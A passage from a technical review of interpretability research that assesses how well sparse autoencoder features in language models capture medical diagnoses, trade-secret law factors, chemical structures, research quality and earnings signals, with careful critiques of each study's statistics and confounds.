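where $f$ is the share of other notes that activate it. On Qwen3-8B, the best features had an average AUC of 0.881 on unseen notes, so $f$ would have to be at least 12%, or 1.2 features out of ten. The adjacent notes activated only 0.6. They would then have to activate *fewer* of the features than notes from other chapters do on average, which is the opposite of what one would expect from neighbouring categories.

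A likely explanation is that fewer than ten features are active on full notes. The paper says that all ten are active "by construction" because they have the highest AUCs, but a feature can have a high AUC without being active on every note. An on-or-off feature that was active on 82% of its own chapter's notes and 6% of the others would have an AUC of 0.88. Under this explanation, the comparison is between about eight active features on a chapter's own notes and 0.6 on the others, which still shows clear specificity.

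To tell whether a feature responds to an illness or only to its vocabulary, researchers would need the kinds of test described earlier, with some notes that describe heart failure without naming it and others that mention it only to rule it out or to report it in a relative.

### Patient questions, a second dictionary and generated text

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the separation carries over to other writing. They applied the chapter directions, which combine many features, to text from a collection of patient questions without refitting them. They report how much of the separation above chance remained:

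$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{new} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{ceiling} - 0.5}$$

| Model | AUC on new text | Ceiling | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.815 | 0.868 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.756 | 0.845 | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.709 | 0.823 | 65% |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.646 | 0.691 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.630 | 0.792 | 45% |

All five results are well above chance, so the directions don't depend entirely on the format of discharge summaries. But the retention figures can make a weak result look strong. II-Medical-8B, a medically fine-tuned model, retains 76% only because its ceiling is low, and its AUC of 0.646 would make it a poor detector. The new texts may also be more like hospital notes than "patient questions" suggests, since the appendix describes them as "note excerpts" from a patient-question collection. Questions written entirely in patients' own words would be a stronger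 test. The paper gives no transfer results for the Gemma models.

To check whether the chapter directions depended on the choice of dictionary, the researchers trained a new one on II-Medical-8B itself, with 65,536 features, 97.4% of variance explained and almost no dead features. They compared its chapter directions with those from the general-purpose dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.835, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones, and the lowest of the seventeen was 0.784. However, each direction is the difference between two average reconstructions, so any two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations well should give similar directions, even if their features are quite different. The check therefore supports the chapter directions but gives little evidence about whether another dictionary would contain the same "circulatory" feature.

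A monitoring tool would also need the signal to last while a model writes. For each model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 170 unseen notes, ten per chapter, and generated up to 2,000 tokens from each. Base models continued the note, and assistant models wrote a clinical assessment. At every token, they projected the activation onto all seventeen chapter directions and subtracted the average projection from the projection onto the true chapter's direction. Averaged over notes, this difference was positive at every position on every model. On Qwen3.5-27B, the effect size stayed near 0.5 from the 100th token to the 2,000th.

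An effect size of 0.5 is modest for a monitor. If it is the average divided by the standard deviation across notes, and the values are roughly normally distributed, the true chapter is above the average of the seventeen at a given token on about 69% of notes, and being above average is much easier than ranking first. The signal could also persist just because the model is writing about the patient with the note still in its context, so the text keeps mentioning the illness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested steering, professional role assignment and clinicians' preferences, but those experiments address the model's output more than what the features distinguish.

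### Explaining medical search results

Generated descriptions, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided, are central to *Explanations that Transfer*, a study of medical search by Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), who work at Doctolib, a French medical booking company. They decomposed three embedding models rather than a chat model. Embedding models give each question or passage a single vector for search. The three were BGE, which is a general model, a version of BGE fine-tuned on clinical data, and Google's Gemini embedding model.

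They trained TopK dictionaries on vectors from CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical passages, mostly from research articles, and 2,000 questions. Besides reconstruction error, the loss included a term for search quality:

$$L_{search} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{+}/\tau}}{e^{s_{+}/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the similarity between a question's features and those of a relevant passage, each $s_j$ is its similarity to some other passage, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. Training therefore shaped the features partly to match questions with answers, so they don't only describe what the embedding model already represented.

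For each feature, MedGemma-4B received the five passages and five questions that activated it most, along with two passages that did not activate it, and wrote a topic label, a short description and keywords. It then used the description to estimate whether the feature was active on new passages from other articles. For the BGE dictionary with 64 active features per text, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.440 with the features' actual activity, and an AUC of 0.739. The correlation was 0.210 for the dimensions of the original BGE vectors, so the features were easier to describe than those dimensions.

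However, a simple list of the most distinctive words in each feature's top examples gave a correlation of 0.439. The written descriptions therefore added almost nothing to the word lists on this test, as one would expect if many of the features track topics through their vocabulary.

Five clinicians then repeated the prediction task on 30 features, with one passage for each. Their averaged judgments were right for 27 of the 30, with three missed activations and no false alarms. Bouchacourt and Brison drew these features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the 90% accuracy applies only to the top 2.5% of the roughly 2,400 features they scored, out of 3,072 in the dictionary. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 97%. A random sample of all the described features would show how well clinicians can predict activations from a typical explanation.

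The explanations generalized only partly to new data. Bouchacourt and Brison applied the same descriptions to five other medical and biological collections, including nutrition questions and public questions from Stack Exchange. The correlation fell from 0.440 to between 0.226 and 0.334, and the AUC fell to between 0.620 and 0.677. Search quality also fell, and with this dictionary the features beat the original BGE vectors on CURE but did worse on all five new collections.

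A feature with a sensible medical label can miss its subject when the usual words are absent. In one search, the query was what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids, and how often, and the features make the ranking error easy to understand. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, although it never mentioned newborns. It activated features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" but not "infant health". The passage with the answer ranked twenty-third. It recommends blood lipid and liver function tests every three months, which any clinician would recognise as laboratory monitoring, but it uses neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring", and the "laboratory" and "surveillance" features were inactive.

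### From chapters to diagnoses

An ICD chapter is much broader than a diagnosis. The circulatory chapter includes heart attacks, strokes, high blood pressure and varicose veins, which need different treatments and often different specialists. A feature could separate this chapter from the others perfectly without distinguishing a heart attack from a stroke.

Some earlier work used finer categories. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small medical encoder using 38,427 notes from the older MIMIC-III database. *DILA* (2024) linked features to individual diagnosis codes through a table of weights, so readers can look up which features count towards a code. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' pairing of notes and codes is therefore less new than they suggest, although they applied it to general language models and tested its effects on the models' output. DILA learned its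 weights to predict codes, so it doesn't show that a general model has a separate feature for each diagnosis.

At this finer level, experts may also disagree about what a feature means. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine*, give the example of a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a blood marker of heart damage). One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". The label matters clinically because the two conditions differ in whether troponin is raised, but a chapter-level test would score them the same because both belong to the circulatory chapter. Metzger and colleagues recommend keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how much the reviewers agree.

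Metzger and colleagues describe a model that suggests acute heart failure while features for fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart and a blood thinner are active. Active features like these can help a reviewer form a hypothesis about what influenced the answer, but they don't show that the model reasoned correctly about the patient or that the diagnosis is right.

Discharge summaries are especially limited as evidence of reasoning because doctors write them after reaching a diagnosis, so a model can represent the right chapter just by reading their conclusions. A harder test would use notes from the first hours of an admission, before anyone had named the disease, and take the labels from the final diagnosis. A feature for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, would be tracking something closer to a diagnosis if it became active on notes about a patient with sudden breathlessness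 and a swollen leg, but stayed inactive on notes about similar patients who turned out to have pneumonia.

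## Which legal distinctions do the features capture?

Lawyers who argue from precedent look for facts that a new dispute shares with earlier ones, such as a signed nondisclosure agreement or a bribed employee. Zhang and Ashley tested whether features can detect 26 such facts from American trade-secret law. Single features detected most of them well, but only in short passages written by a language model. A classifier that used words alone did at least as well on those passages.

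### Factors in trade-secret disputes

The 26 facts come from CATO, a system that Vincent Aleven developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s to teach students to argue from cases. Each fact, called a *factor*, favours one side without deciding the case. Thirteen favour the plaintiff and thirteen the defendant, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). The factors largely follow the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law.

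*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) gives the legal reasoning behind the factors. A nondisclosure agreement signed by the defendant favours the plaintiff, because the plaintiff took reasonable steps to protect the secret. The defendant benefits if the plaintiff revealed the information during their negotiations, because the plaintiff gave the property away. The defendant also benefits if they were an employee and the sole developer of the plaintiff's product, because inventors should have some rights in their own inventions.

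Researchers can then represent a whole case as a set of plaintiff factors, a set of defendant factors and an outcome. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) does this for 32 publicly available trade-secret cases. If a plaintiff won despite revealing the secret in negotiations, the plaintiff factor might be a nondisclosure agreement and the defendant factor might be the disclosure. A later plaintiff with the same two factors would cite that case, and the defendant would look for a factor that distinguishes the new dispute.

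### How well a few features detect the factors

Real judgments usually contain several factors. To study each one separately, Zhang and Ashley had Tencent's Hy3 model write passages of two to four sentences, each expressing one factor. A second model checked every passage against all 26 factor definitions, and a third settled disagreements. They kept a passage only if the checks confirmed its factor and found no others, apart from any that the factor logically implies. This left 6,992 passages that express a factor and 901 that express none, split about equally between training and testing.

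People then checked a random 220 passages without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the labels on 217. That is good evidence for the labels overall but not for each factor, because the sample contained only eight passages per factor. If a tenth of one factor's passages were mislabeled, a sample of eight would include none of them 43% of the time. The filtering also tends to remove passages in which a factor's presence is debatable, which are the ones lawyers would argue about.

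The table shows the average AUC over the 26 factors at the middle of the three layers tested in each model.

| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| One selected feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five selected features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Choosing the best layer on the test set does not inflate these averages, because they use one layer per model. It may slightly inflate the AUCs that Zhang and Ashley list for the best single feature for each factor.

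Some factors need more than one feature. The hardest was the defendant's use of materials under confidentiality restrictions. The best single features for it reached AUCs of only 0.861, 0.911 and 0.893 in the three models. Using five features raised the AUCs to between 0.965 and 0.970. One feature may not be enough because the factor combines two facts, the restriction and the use. A feature for confidentiality alone would also be active on passages about nondisclosure agreements.

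The selection was fairly stable. For Qwen3-8B, Zhang and Ashley resampled the training passages three times, chose five features each time, and measured how much the sets overlapped. Of the 26 factors, 22 met the required average Jaccard similarity of 0.6, which means sharing about four of the five features. For each of the other four factors, ten further rounds chose only eight or nine different features in total. However, all the samples came from the same collection of passages, so features that responded to that collection's stock phrases would be just as stable.

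### Possible and actual reverse engineering

CATO has separate factors for information that someone *could* learn by reverse engineering and information that the defendant *did* learn that way. Both favour the defendant, but they support different arguments. American law allows a company to buy a rival's product and take it apart to see how it works, so a defendant who did this can argue that it obtained the secret properly. If reverse engineering was possible but the defendant didn't do it, the defendant can still argue that the information was never much of a secret, but may have obtained it improperly, for example by bribing an employee.

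In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 at layer 7 is the best single indicator of both factors. It may respond to reverse engineering as a topic, whether or not anyone did it. If a lawyer used this feature to search case files for defendants who had reverse-engineered a product, the results could include defendants who had stolen the plans for a product that was easy to copy.

The two factors have different best features in the other two models, but this doesn't show that those features can tell them apart. When testing a feature for possible reverse engineering, Zhang and Ashley left out passages whose factors imply that it was possible. These presumably include all the passages about actual reverse engineering. When they tested for actual reverse engineering, passages about the possible kind did count as negatives, but they made up only about 135 of some 3,800. A feature that couldn't distinguish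 the two factors at all, but was perfect otherwise, would therefore have an AUC of

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{135}{3{,}800} \approx 0.98$$

This is higher than the average for the best single features, so the test hardly penalises the confusion that matters most to a lawyer.

Passages with nearly the same words but different facts would directly test whether the features capture a legal distinction. In these invented examples, a company called Orrin is accused of stealing a glue formula.

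| Passage | Feature for the topic | Feature for possible reverse engineering | Feature for actual reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin's chemists could have found the formula by analysing a sample, but they got it from a former employee. | active | active | inactive |
| Orrin's chemists found the formula by analysing a sample, and never spoke to a former employee. | active | active | active |
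| Orrin's chemists analysed a sample but could not have found the formula that way, so they got it from a former employee. | active | inactive | inactive |

In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature is also the best one for both information that competitors knew and information that was available from public sources. Information often fits both descriptions, but a formula could be in an old journal that no competitor has read, or several competitors could know it and each keep it secret.

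### What the result says about legal knowledge

The passages themselves help explain the word-based classifier's near-perfect score. Zhang and Ashley print four examples of a plaintiff who took no security measures. The examples differ in industry, type of information or writing style, but three contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls". No complete passage appears in both the training and test sets, but a phrase like this could. A feature for unprotected computer files would then look like a feature for the legal factor.

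Even a feature that tracked the facts perfectly would be only weak evidence of legal knowledge. A reader with no legal training can see that a shared drive had no access controls, but recognising that this weakens the plaintiff's case takes legal knowledge. No experiment in the study tests whether the models represent which side a fact favours. Zhang and Ashley suggest adding passages with access restrictions that have no legal significance. For example, a laboratory might lock its doors to protect visitors from fumes. A feature that was equally active on this passage and on one about guarding a secret formula would be tracking locked doors regardless of their legal significance.

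Zhang and Ashley also did not change any features to see whether the models' answers changed. Their results therefore support only the conclusion that small base models represent facts that matter in trade-secret law, or the usual wording of those facts, in a form that a few features can detect. It is unknown whether the models use these features when they answer a legal question.

Zhang and Ashley propose next applying the same classifiers, without retraining them, to full judgments and case files. The 32 coded cases would be a natural place to start, but with so few cases only strong effects would be detectable. If a factor were present in 8 of them, the AUC of an irrelevant feature would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so even an AUC of 0.70 could easily be due to chance. Judgments also describe disputed facts, and a feature might be active on an allegation that the court later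 rejected.

### Statutes and judgments

The evidence about other kinds of legal text consists mostly of individual features with machine-written descriptions. Neuronpedia displays a GPT-2 feature described as "references to legal statutes or regulations". Its direction makes GPT-2 more likely to produce "statute", "statutes" and "statutory", so it may track a family of words. Another GPT-2 feature, described as representing legal language and references to court cases, promotes the section symbol, the paragraph symbol and "ILCS", the abbreviation for the statutes of Illinois. This suggests that it responds to American citation style, although "Infantry" is also among the words it promotes most. A feature in a Llama Scope dictionary is described as relating to court proceedings and judgments, but this description is too general to show whether the feature distinguishes a court's decision from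 one party's argument.

A legal feature in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes a feature for case citations and court districts. Its closest match in a dictionary trained with a different method mixes legal terms with hormones and immune proteins. The similarity between the two features' directions was 0.003, or practically none.

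Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, looked for legal features by comparing feature activity on legal passages with activity on Wikipedia text. They then strengthened the selected features while GPT-2 continued fragments of everyday conversation. The output's similarity to the legal passages rose from 0.14 to 0.55, the highest value among the three fields tested. But a separate classifier labelled only 42% of the output as legal, compared with 97% for medicine and 100% for finance. One continuation included "appeal grounds", "Court proceedings" and "Court of Appeal", which suggests that the features mainly carry legal vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues note that their similarity score captures vocabulary and topic but not coherence or accuracy.

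### Law in other countries and languages

The broadest comparison of legal systems uses neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions on Chinese, American and Swiss law, and tests of medicine, mathematics, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by its estimated effect on the probability of the correct answer. They then set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero and repeated the test.

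Switching off the selected neurons cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the American questions from 70.8% to 0.2%, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 71.0%. For each question, the model must choose among five descriptions of what a court decided, so guessing would score about 20%. A model that had only lost its legal knowledge should score about the same, so a score near zero suggests that Qwen3-14B stopped giving usable answers.

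The evidence for neurons shared across legal systems is weak. In three of the models, switching off the neurons for one legal task tended to reduce accuracy on the other two, and the three legal tasks shared relatively many neurons. In several models, however, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with the neurons for medicine and physical common sense. After Onami and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered for all seven tasks, switching off the rest reduced accuracy almost only on the task used to find them. This result is more consistent with neurons specific to a particular test than with neurons for law in general. Some baselines are also hard to interpret, since Qwen3-8B scored 14.2% on the Swiss questions normally and 43.6% with random neurons switched off.

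Other studies of how models process legal text do not use features. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, measured which combinations of input phrases influence a model's legal judgments. They found that a significant portion of these combinations could reflect misleading or irrelevant reasoning, even when the judgment looked correct. *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (2024) compares how a general model and two versions of it trained on legal text attend to words that express legal concepts. Researchers have used features in models trained to give bad legal advice, but mainly to study the resulting misbehaviour.

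As of October 2026, Zhang and Ashley's study appears to be the only published one that compares sparse autoencoder features with categories defined by legal experts, though there may be others in law journals or in languages other than English. It covers one area of American law, in English. No comparable study seems to exist for contract clauses, statutes or the law of another country.

The Swiss questions that Onami and colleagues used could help fill this gap, because some are in English. Researchers could compare Swiss and American law in the same language, using a doctrine that only one system has. American contract law generally requires each side to give something in exchange for the other's promise, while Swiss law does not. A feature for this doctrine should be active on an American question whose answer depends on a missing exchange, and inactive on a Swiss question about the same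 promise.

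## What do the features capture in scientific and financial texts?

Many scientific and financial texts have recorded outcomes, such as how many citations a paper receives or whether a company's next results beat forecasts. Researchers have used features to predict these outcomes, which serve as labels without paying experts to annotate the texts. But a feature can predict citations without tracking research quality, and the language model's training data may have included the outcome.

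### Research quality and its outward signs

McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, looked for features that predict the standing of computer science papers, starting from a collection of 38,639. Their three measures of standing were the number of citations a paper received in five years, its journal's SJR score and its journal's h-index. The SJR score counts citations but gives more weight to those from prestigious journals, and the h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the journal's articles have at least *h* citations each. For each measure, the researchers kept only the top and bottom quarters of papers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

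They had Gemma-2 2B or 9B write a three-sentence summary of each paper. They then ran the summary through a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features and averaged each feature's strength over the tokens. A decision tree, which sorts papers by a short series of thresholds on single features, then predicted the quarter. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the prompts used to request the summaries.

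| Measure predicted | Features: 2B, layer 20 | Features: 9B, layer 20 | Features: 9B, layer 31 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's citations | 66.7% | 72.1% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| Journal's SJR | 75.9% | 74.6% | 73.3% | 80.8% |
| Journal's h-index | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 82.7% |

A few features therefore carry a fair amount of information about all three measures. For citations, each of the three trees used a feature for surveys and literature reviews. Other features responded to popular technologies, such as big data and cloud computing. McCoubrey and colleagues suggest that such papers are easier to find and reuse, which would explain their citations even if the research is no better.

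For the journal measures, many of the features mark subfields, such as wireless communication, electricity grids and computer vision. All papers in a journal share its SJR and h-index, so a classifier can do well just by recognising the journal from its subject. The paper describes a 70:30 split into training and test papers but doesn't specify whether each journal's papers were kept in the same set. If they weren't, a feature for mobile phone standards could help predict the rank of a telecommunications journal without capturing anything else about the individual paper. BERT's large lead on the two journal measures fits this explanation, because BERT can use every word in its input to recognise a journal.

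The features most likely to capture merit are those for research methods, such as clinical trials, qualitative methods and data analysis. McCoubrey and colleagues take these as a sign that the models implicitly understand rigour. But a feature for randomised trials might be just as active on a description of a badly run trial as on one of a well-run trial. A stronger test would use pairs of summaries that are identical except that one reports that half the patients dropped out.

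The feature descriptions are uncertain. The researchers wrote them by hand, using Neuronpedia and papers in which each feature was strong or weak. They call 5 of the 15 citation features ambiguous. They describe feature 12691 of the 2B model as physics terms in the citation table but as academic language in the tables for the journal measures.

Overall, the results suggest that the features capture outward signs of quality more than merit. Researchers could separate the two by comparing papers of the same type, subfield and year, using expert reviews as the measure of merit.

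### Families of features in research abstracts

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an earlier paper by O'Neill and a different team, studied how features for scientific subjects relate to one another. The team trained dictionaries on vectors that each represent a whole abstract in astronomy or computer science, and grouped the features into families that run from general to specific. As a hypothetical example, a family might have a general feature for galaxies and narrower ones for spiral galaxies and colliding galaxies. These families could partly reflect wording, since "spiral galaxy" contains the word "galaxy".

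Searchers can also use features to adjust a query. Someone looking for observations of dark matter could weaken a feature for computer simulations without changing the rest of the query, which is hard to do by adding or removing words. But an astronomy search could miss relevant abstracts that lack the usual words, a problem the later Doctolib study found in medical search.

### Checking features against molecular structure

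Features in chemical language models can be checked against molecular structure, which is a firmer standard than a written description. These models read molecules as strings of characters in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is "CCO", for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom (the hydrogen is implied). The string specifies which atoms are bonded, so a program can determine whether the molecule contains a given group of atoms. Researchers can then test a feature on millions of molecules without asking anyone to interpret it.

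Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, an IBM model that represents each molecule by the values of 768 neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features on 5 million molecules, then tested how well individual features and individual neurons could detect each of 14 chemical groups. The table gives the best F1 scores for six of the groups.

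| Group | Share of the 5 million molecules | Best feature | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 |
| Phosphoric acid | 0.4% | 0.571 | 0.075 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 |

The features' advantage is largest for rare groups. For very common groups, a high score means little. If 88.3% of molecules contain alkyl carbon, a detector that always answers "yes" has an F1 of

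$$\frac{2 \times 0.883}{1 + 0.883} = 0.938$$

which is exactly the best neuron's score. The perfect score for nitrate also needs some caution. Cohen and colleagues report the highest score across five test portions of the data, and the search covered thousands of features. Several scores for rare groups are close to simple fractions, such as 2/3 and 4/7, as one would expect if each portion had only a handful of molecules with the group.

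Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, used a larger and stricter check on a different model, MolFormer. They compared features at five layers with nearly 5,000 structural patterns. They selected matches with an F1 of at least 0.5 on 250,000 molecules and kept those that met the same threshold on another 250,000. Many features in the early layers matched single atoms. Later layers had more features for atoms in particular surroundings, such as a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen.

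Other features tracked the notation. One responded to closing brackets and became weaker towards the end of the string, while another was active on everything except carbon. A molecule can be written as several valid strings, depending on which atom comes first. Kenneth and colleagues found that rewriting a string in another valid form changed the active features more than introducing errors that made it invalid. This test separates form from content more cleanly than most paraphrases of text can, because both valid strings describe exactly the same molecule.

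The standard covers a molecule's structure better than its function. Both papers note that chemistry has no equivalent of the large reference databases that describe what proteins do. Cohen and colleagues found a feature that was active on three compounds that all act on opioid receptors, although one differs considerably in structure from the other two. The result is worth following up, but three molecules are too few to show that this is a feature for opioids.

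No program can determine whether a paragraph is about nitrates as reliably as it can check a chemical structure for a nitrate group. The paragraph may mention nitrates only to rule them out, or discuss a fertiliser without saying what is in it, and two chemists could reasonably label it differently. Researchers could partly address this by using the names of compounds with known structures. Nitroglycerin and the heart drug nicorandil both contain a nitrate group, whereas nitrobenzene contains a nitro group. A feature that was active on passages about nitroglycerin and nitrobenzene but not nicorandil would probably be responding to the letters "nitro".

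### Predicting earnings surprises from conference calls

Companies hold conference calls with analysts each quarter to discuss their results. Zhang, Liu and Du (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, used transcripts of 9,324 calls by large American companies, from 2012 to 2014, to predict whether the *next* quarter's earnings would beat the forecasts. They defined the surprise as

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{\text{reported earnings per share} - \text{average forecast}}{\text{standard deviation of forecasts}}$$

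If analysts expect \$1.00 on average, with a standard deviation of \$0.04, and the company reports \$1.03, the surprise is 0.75. The researchers discarded cases with a surprise between −0.5 and 0.5.

They ran up to 20,000 tokens of each transcript through Gemma-2 2B or 9B and added up each feature's strength over the call. They selected the features that best separated positive from negative surprises and fitted a simple classifier to them. The AUC was 0.657 with 1,500 features from the 2B model and 0.668 with 4,500 features from the 9B model. Two classifiers trained on the 2B model's final-layer activation at the last token reached AUCs of 0.628 and 0.634.

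The comparison is uneven because the features are summed over the whole call, while the raw activations come only from the last token, at the end of the closing remarks. A fairer baseline would sum the raw activations over every token too. The advantage also depends on the layer. Features from layer 12 of the 2B model gave the AUC of 0.657, but those from layers 5 and 20 gave 0.632 and 0.635, about the same as the baselines. With 1,389 test calls, an AUC has a standard error of at least about 0.015, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are not very reliable.

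The best accuracy, 80.1%, may look more impressive than an AUC of 0.668 only because most test cases were positive surprises. The summary of the data doesn't give their share, but if it were 79%, always predicting a positive surprise would be right 79% of the time.

The most important features reveal little about what predicts an earnings surprise. According to their Neuronpedia descriptions, they respond to contracts and warranties, wealth, positive evaluations, urban environments, economic regulation and expressions of uncertainty, among other things. Zhang and colleagues consider all of these relevant to corporate earnings. But a feature for urban environments might just identify property companies, which could have had a good or bad year together. The description also doesn't show whether the feature counts towards a positive or a negative surprise.

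### Economic concepts in the news

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2026, first version August 2025), Chen, Didisheim and colleagues started with 46 economic topics, such as inflation, leverage and risk aversion, instead of starting with features. They had a language model write texts about each topic, then assigned each feature to the topic on which it was most strongly and selectively active. This step kept 7,278 of the 131,072 features in a Gemma Scope dictionary for the assistant version of Gemma-2 9B. The comparison texts were all economic, so the procedure separates economic topics from one another better than it separates economics from other subjects.

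Next, they gave the model *Wall Street Journal* articles and asked whether each would raise or lower one of fourteen economic variables. To measure how much feature $j$ contributed to an answer, they multiplied its strength at each token by the answer's sensitivity to it:

$$c_j = \sum_{\text{tokens}} z_j \times \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} \qquad \ell = \log\frac{P(\text{increase})}{P(\text{decrease})}$$

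A feature with a strength of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.05 at one token would contribute 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 towards "increase". Features for corporate finance made up 61% of the total contribution for forecasts of business investment. Features for the wider economy had the largest share for forecasts of consumer spending, at 34%. Features for financial markets had the largest share for interest rates on top-rated corporate bonds, at 31%, most of it from fixed income, the topic that includes bonds.

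These results are plausible, but they partly reflect the question. The prompt names the variable after the article, and the model processes text from left to right, so the features active on the article's words are the same for all fourteen questions. Any differences must come from the tokens after the article or from the sensitivities. The contributions are also approximations, which the researchers could check by switching off a topic's features and measuring how much the forecast changes.

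The measured contributions only partly matched the weights the model gave when Chen and colleagues asked it to weight the topics by importance. For four of the variables, including the bond rate, the two had no statistically significant correlation.

They also used the features to predict share prices from 2.1 million Reuters news alerts. They trained a new classifier each year on the previous four years of data. Each day, they simulated buying the fifth of companies with the most favorable predictions and betting against the fifth with the least favorable. The table compares the features with the same model's final-layer activations. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the variability of returns, so higher is better.

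| Input | Sharpe ratio, companies weighted equally | Sharpe ratio, weighted by size | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer activations | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

The features therefore kept the useful information and may have made it easier for a simple classifier to use. Each prediction was only slightly better than chance, but small advantages add up over many companies and days. Of the ten strongest features, four concerned the wider economy, four financial markets and two corporate finance. The paper also describes using some of the features to steer the model, for example to make it more risk-averse.

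### Did the model already know the outcome?

All the earnings results in the study by Zhang and colleagues were public about a decade before Gemma 2 appeared in 2024. The model's training data may have included them, so a company's name could activate features that reflect its later success. The researchers trained their classifier on earlier calls than they tested it on, but this does not remove what Gemma 2 had learned in its own training. They also describe the test set inconsistently, as the second half of 2014, a random half of 2014, and 2011.

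The same problem could affect the study of scientific quality. A model trained years after a paper came out may have seen many references to it, so the model's summary could reflect the paper's reputation.

Chen and colleagues address the issue more directly, acknowledging that the model's training data may have improved its agreement with professional economic forecasts. In at least one case, though, the model clearly wasn't reproducing a memorized outcome, because it predicted that the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills would rise during the 2008 financial crisis, when the central bank was cutting rates. For share prices, they argue that any leakage from the training data affects the features and the final-layer activations alike, so the comparison is still fair. This assumes that both preserve memorized outcomes equally well, which nobody has shown. They also cite evidence that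 small models are less likely to memorize the daily returns of individual companies.

The results for small sets of features have a separate leak, because the choice of 10 or 50 features for the early years drew on data from later ones. According to a footnote, the researchers ranked the features once, by their average weights over all the training periods, and used the same top features every year. The result for all 7,278 features doesn't have this problem.

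A cleaner test would use only texts and outcomes from after the model's training data ends. The Reuters alerts run to the end of 2024, and Gemma 2 came out in the middle of that year, so the last few months provide a small test. For older texts, researchers could remove company names and dates and check how much the predictions get worse. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model was relying on information about the company from its training data, although using some of that information, such as the company's industry, would be legitimate.

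## How reliable are the features as measurements?

A feature can score well on one dataset and still be an unreliable measurement of a diagnosis or a legal factor. A simpler classifier might do better on the same activations, and a second dictionary might not contain the feature. The feature might respond to a few words, or miss cases that any specialist would recognise.

### Simpler classifiers on the same activations

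Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each text, they took Gemma-2 9B's activation at the last token and encoded it with a Gemma Scope autoencoder. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods, including logistic regression, trained directly on the activations.

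To avoid rewarding luck, the researchers picked the method with the highest validation AUC for each task and only then checked its test AUC. They did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with the feature classifiers added. The feature classifiers had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

On average, features brought no improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues trained on as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, or flipped up to half of the labels. Features could have helped with scarce or unreliable labels because the dictionary has already divided the activation into likely concepts. They also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French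 ones, because it was not active on the French phrase. A heart-failure feature chosen on English notes could fail on French notes in Montreal for the same reason.

An uneven comparison can hide this result. On 60 of the datasets, classifiers that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text beat baselines that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. When the baselines also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. The study of earnings calls made the same uneven comparison.

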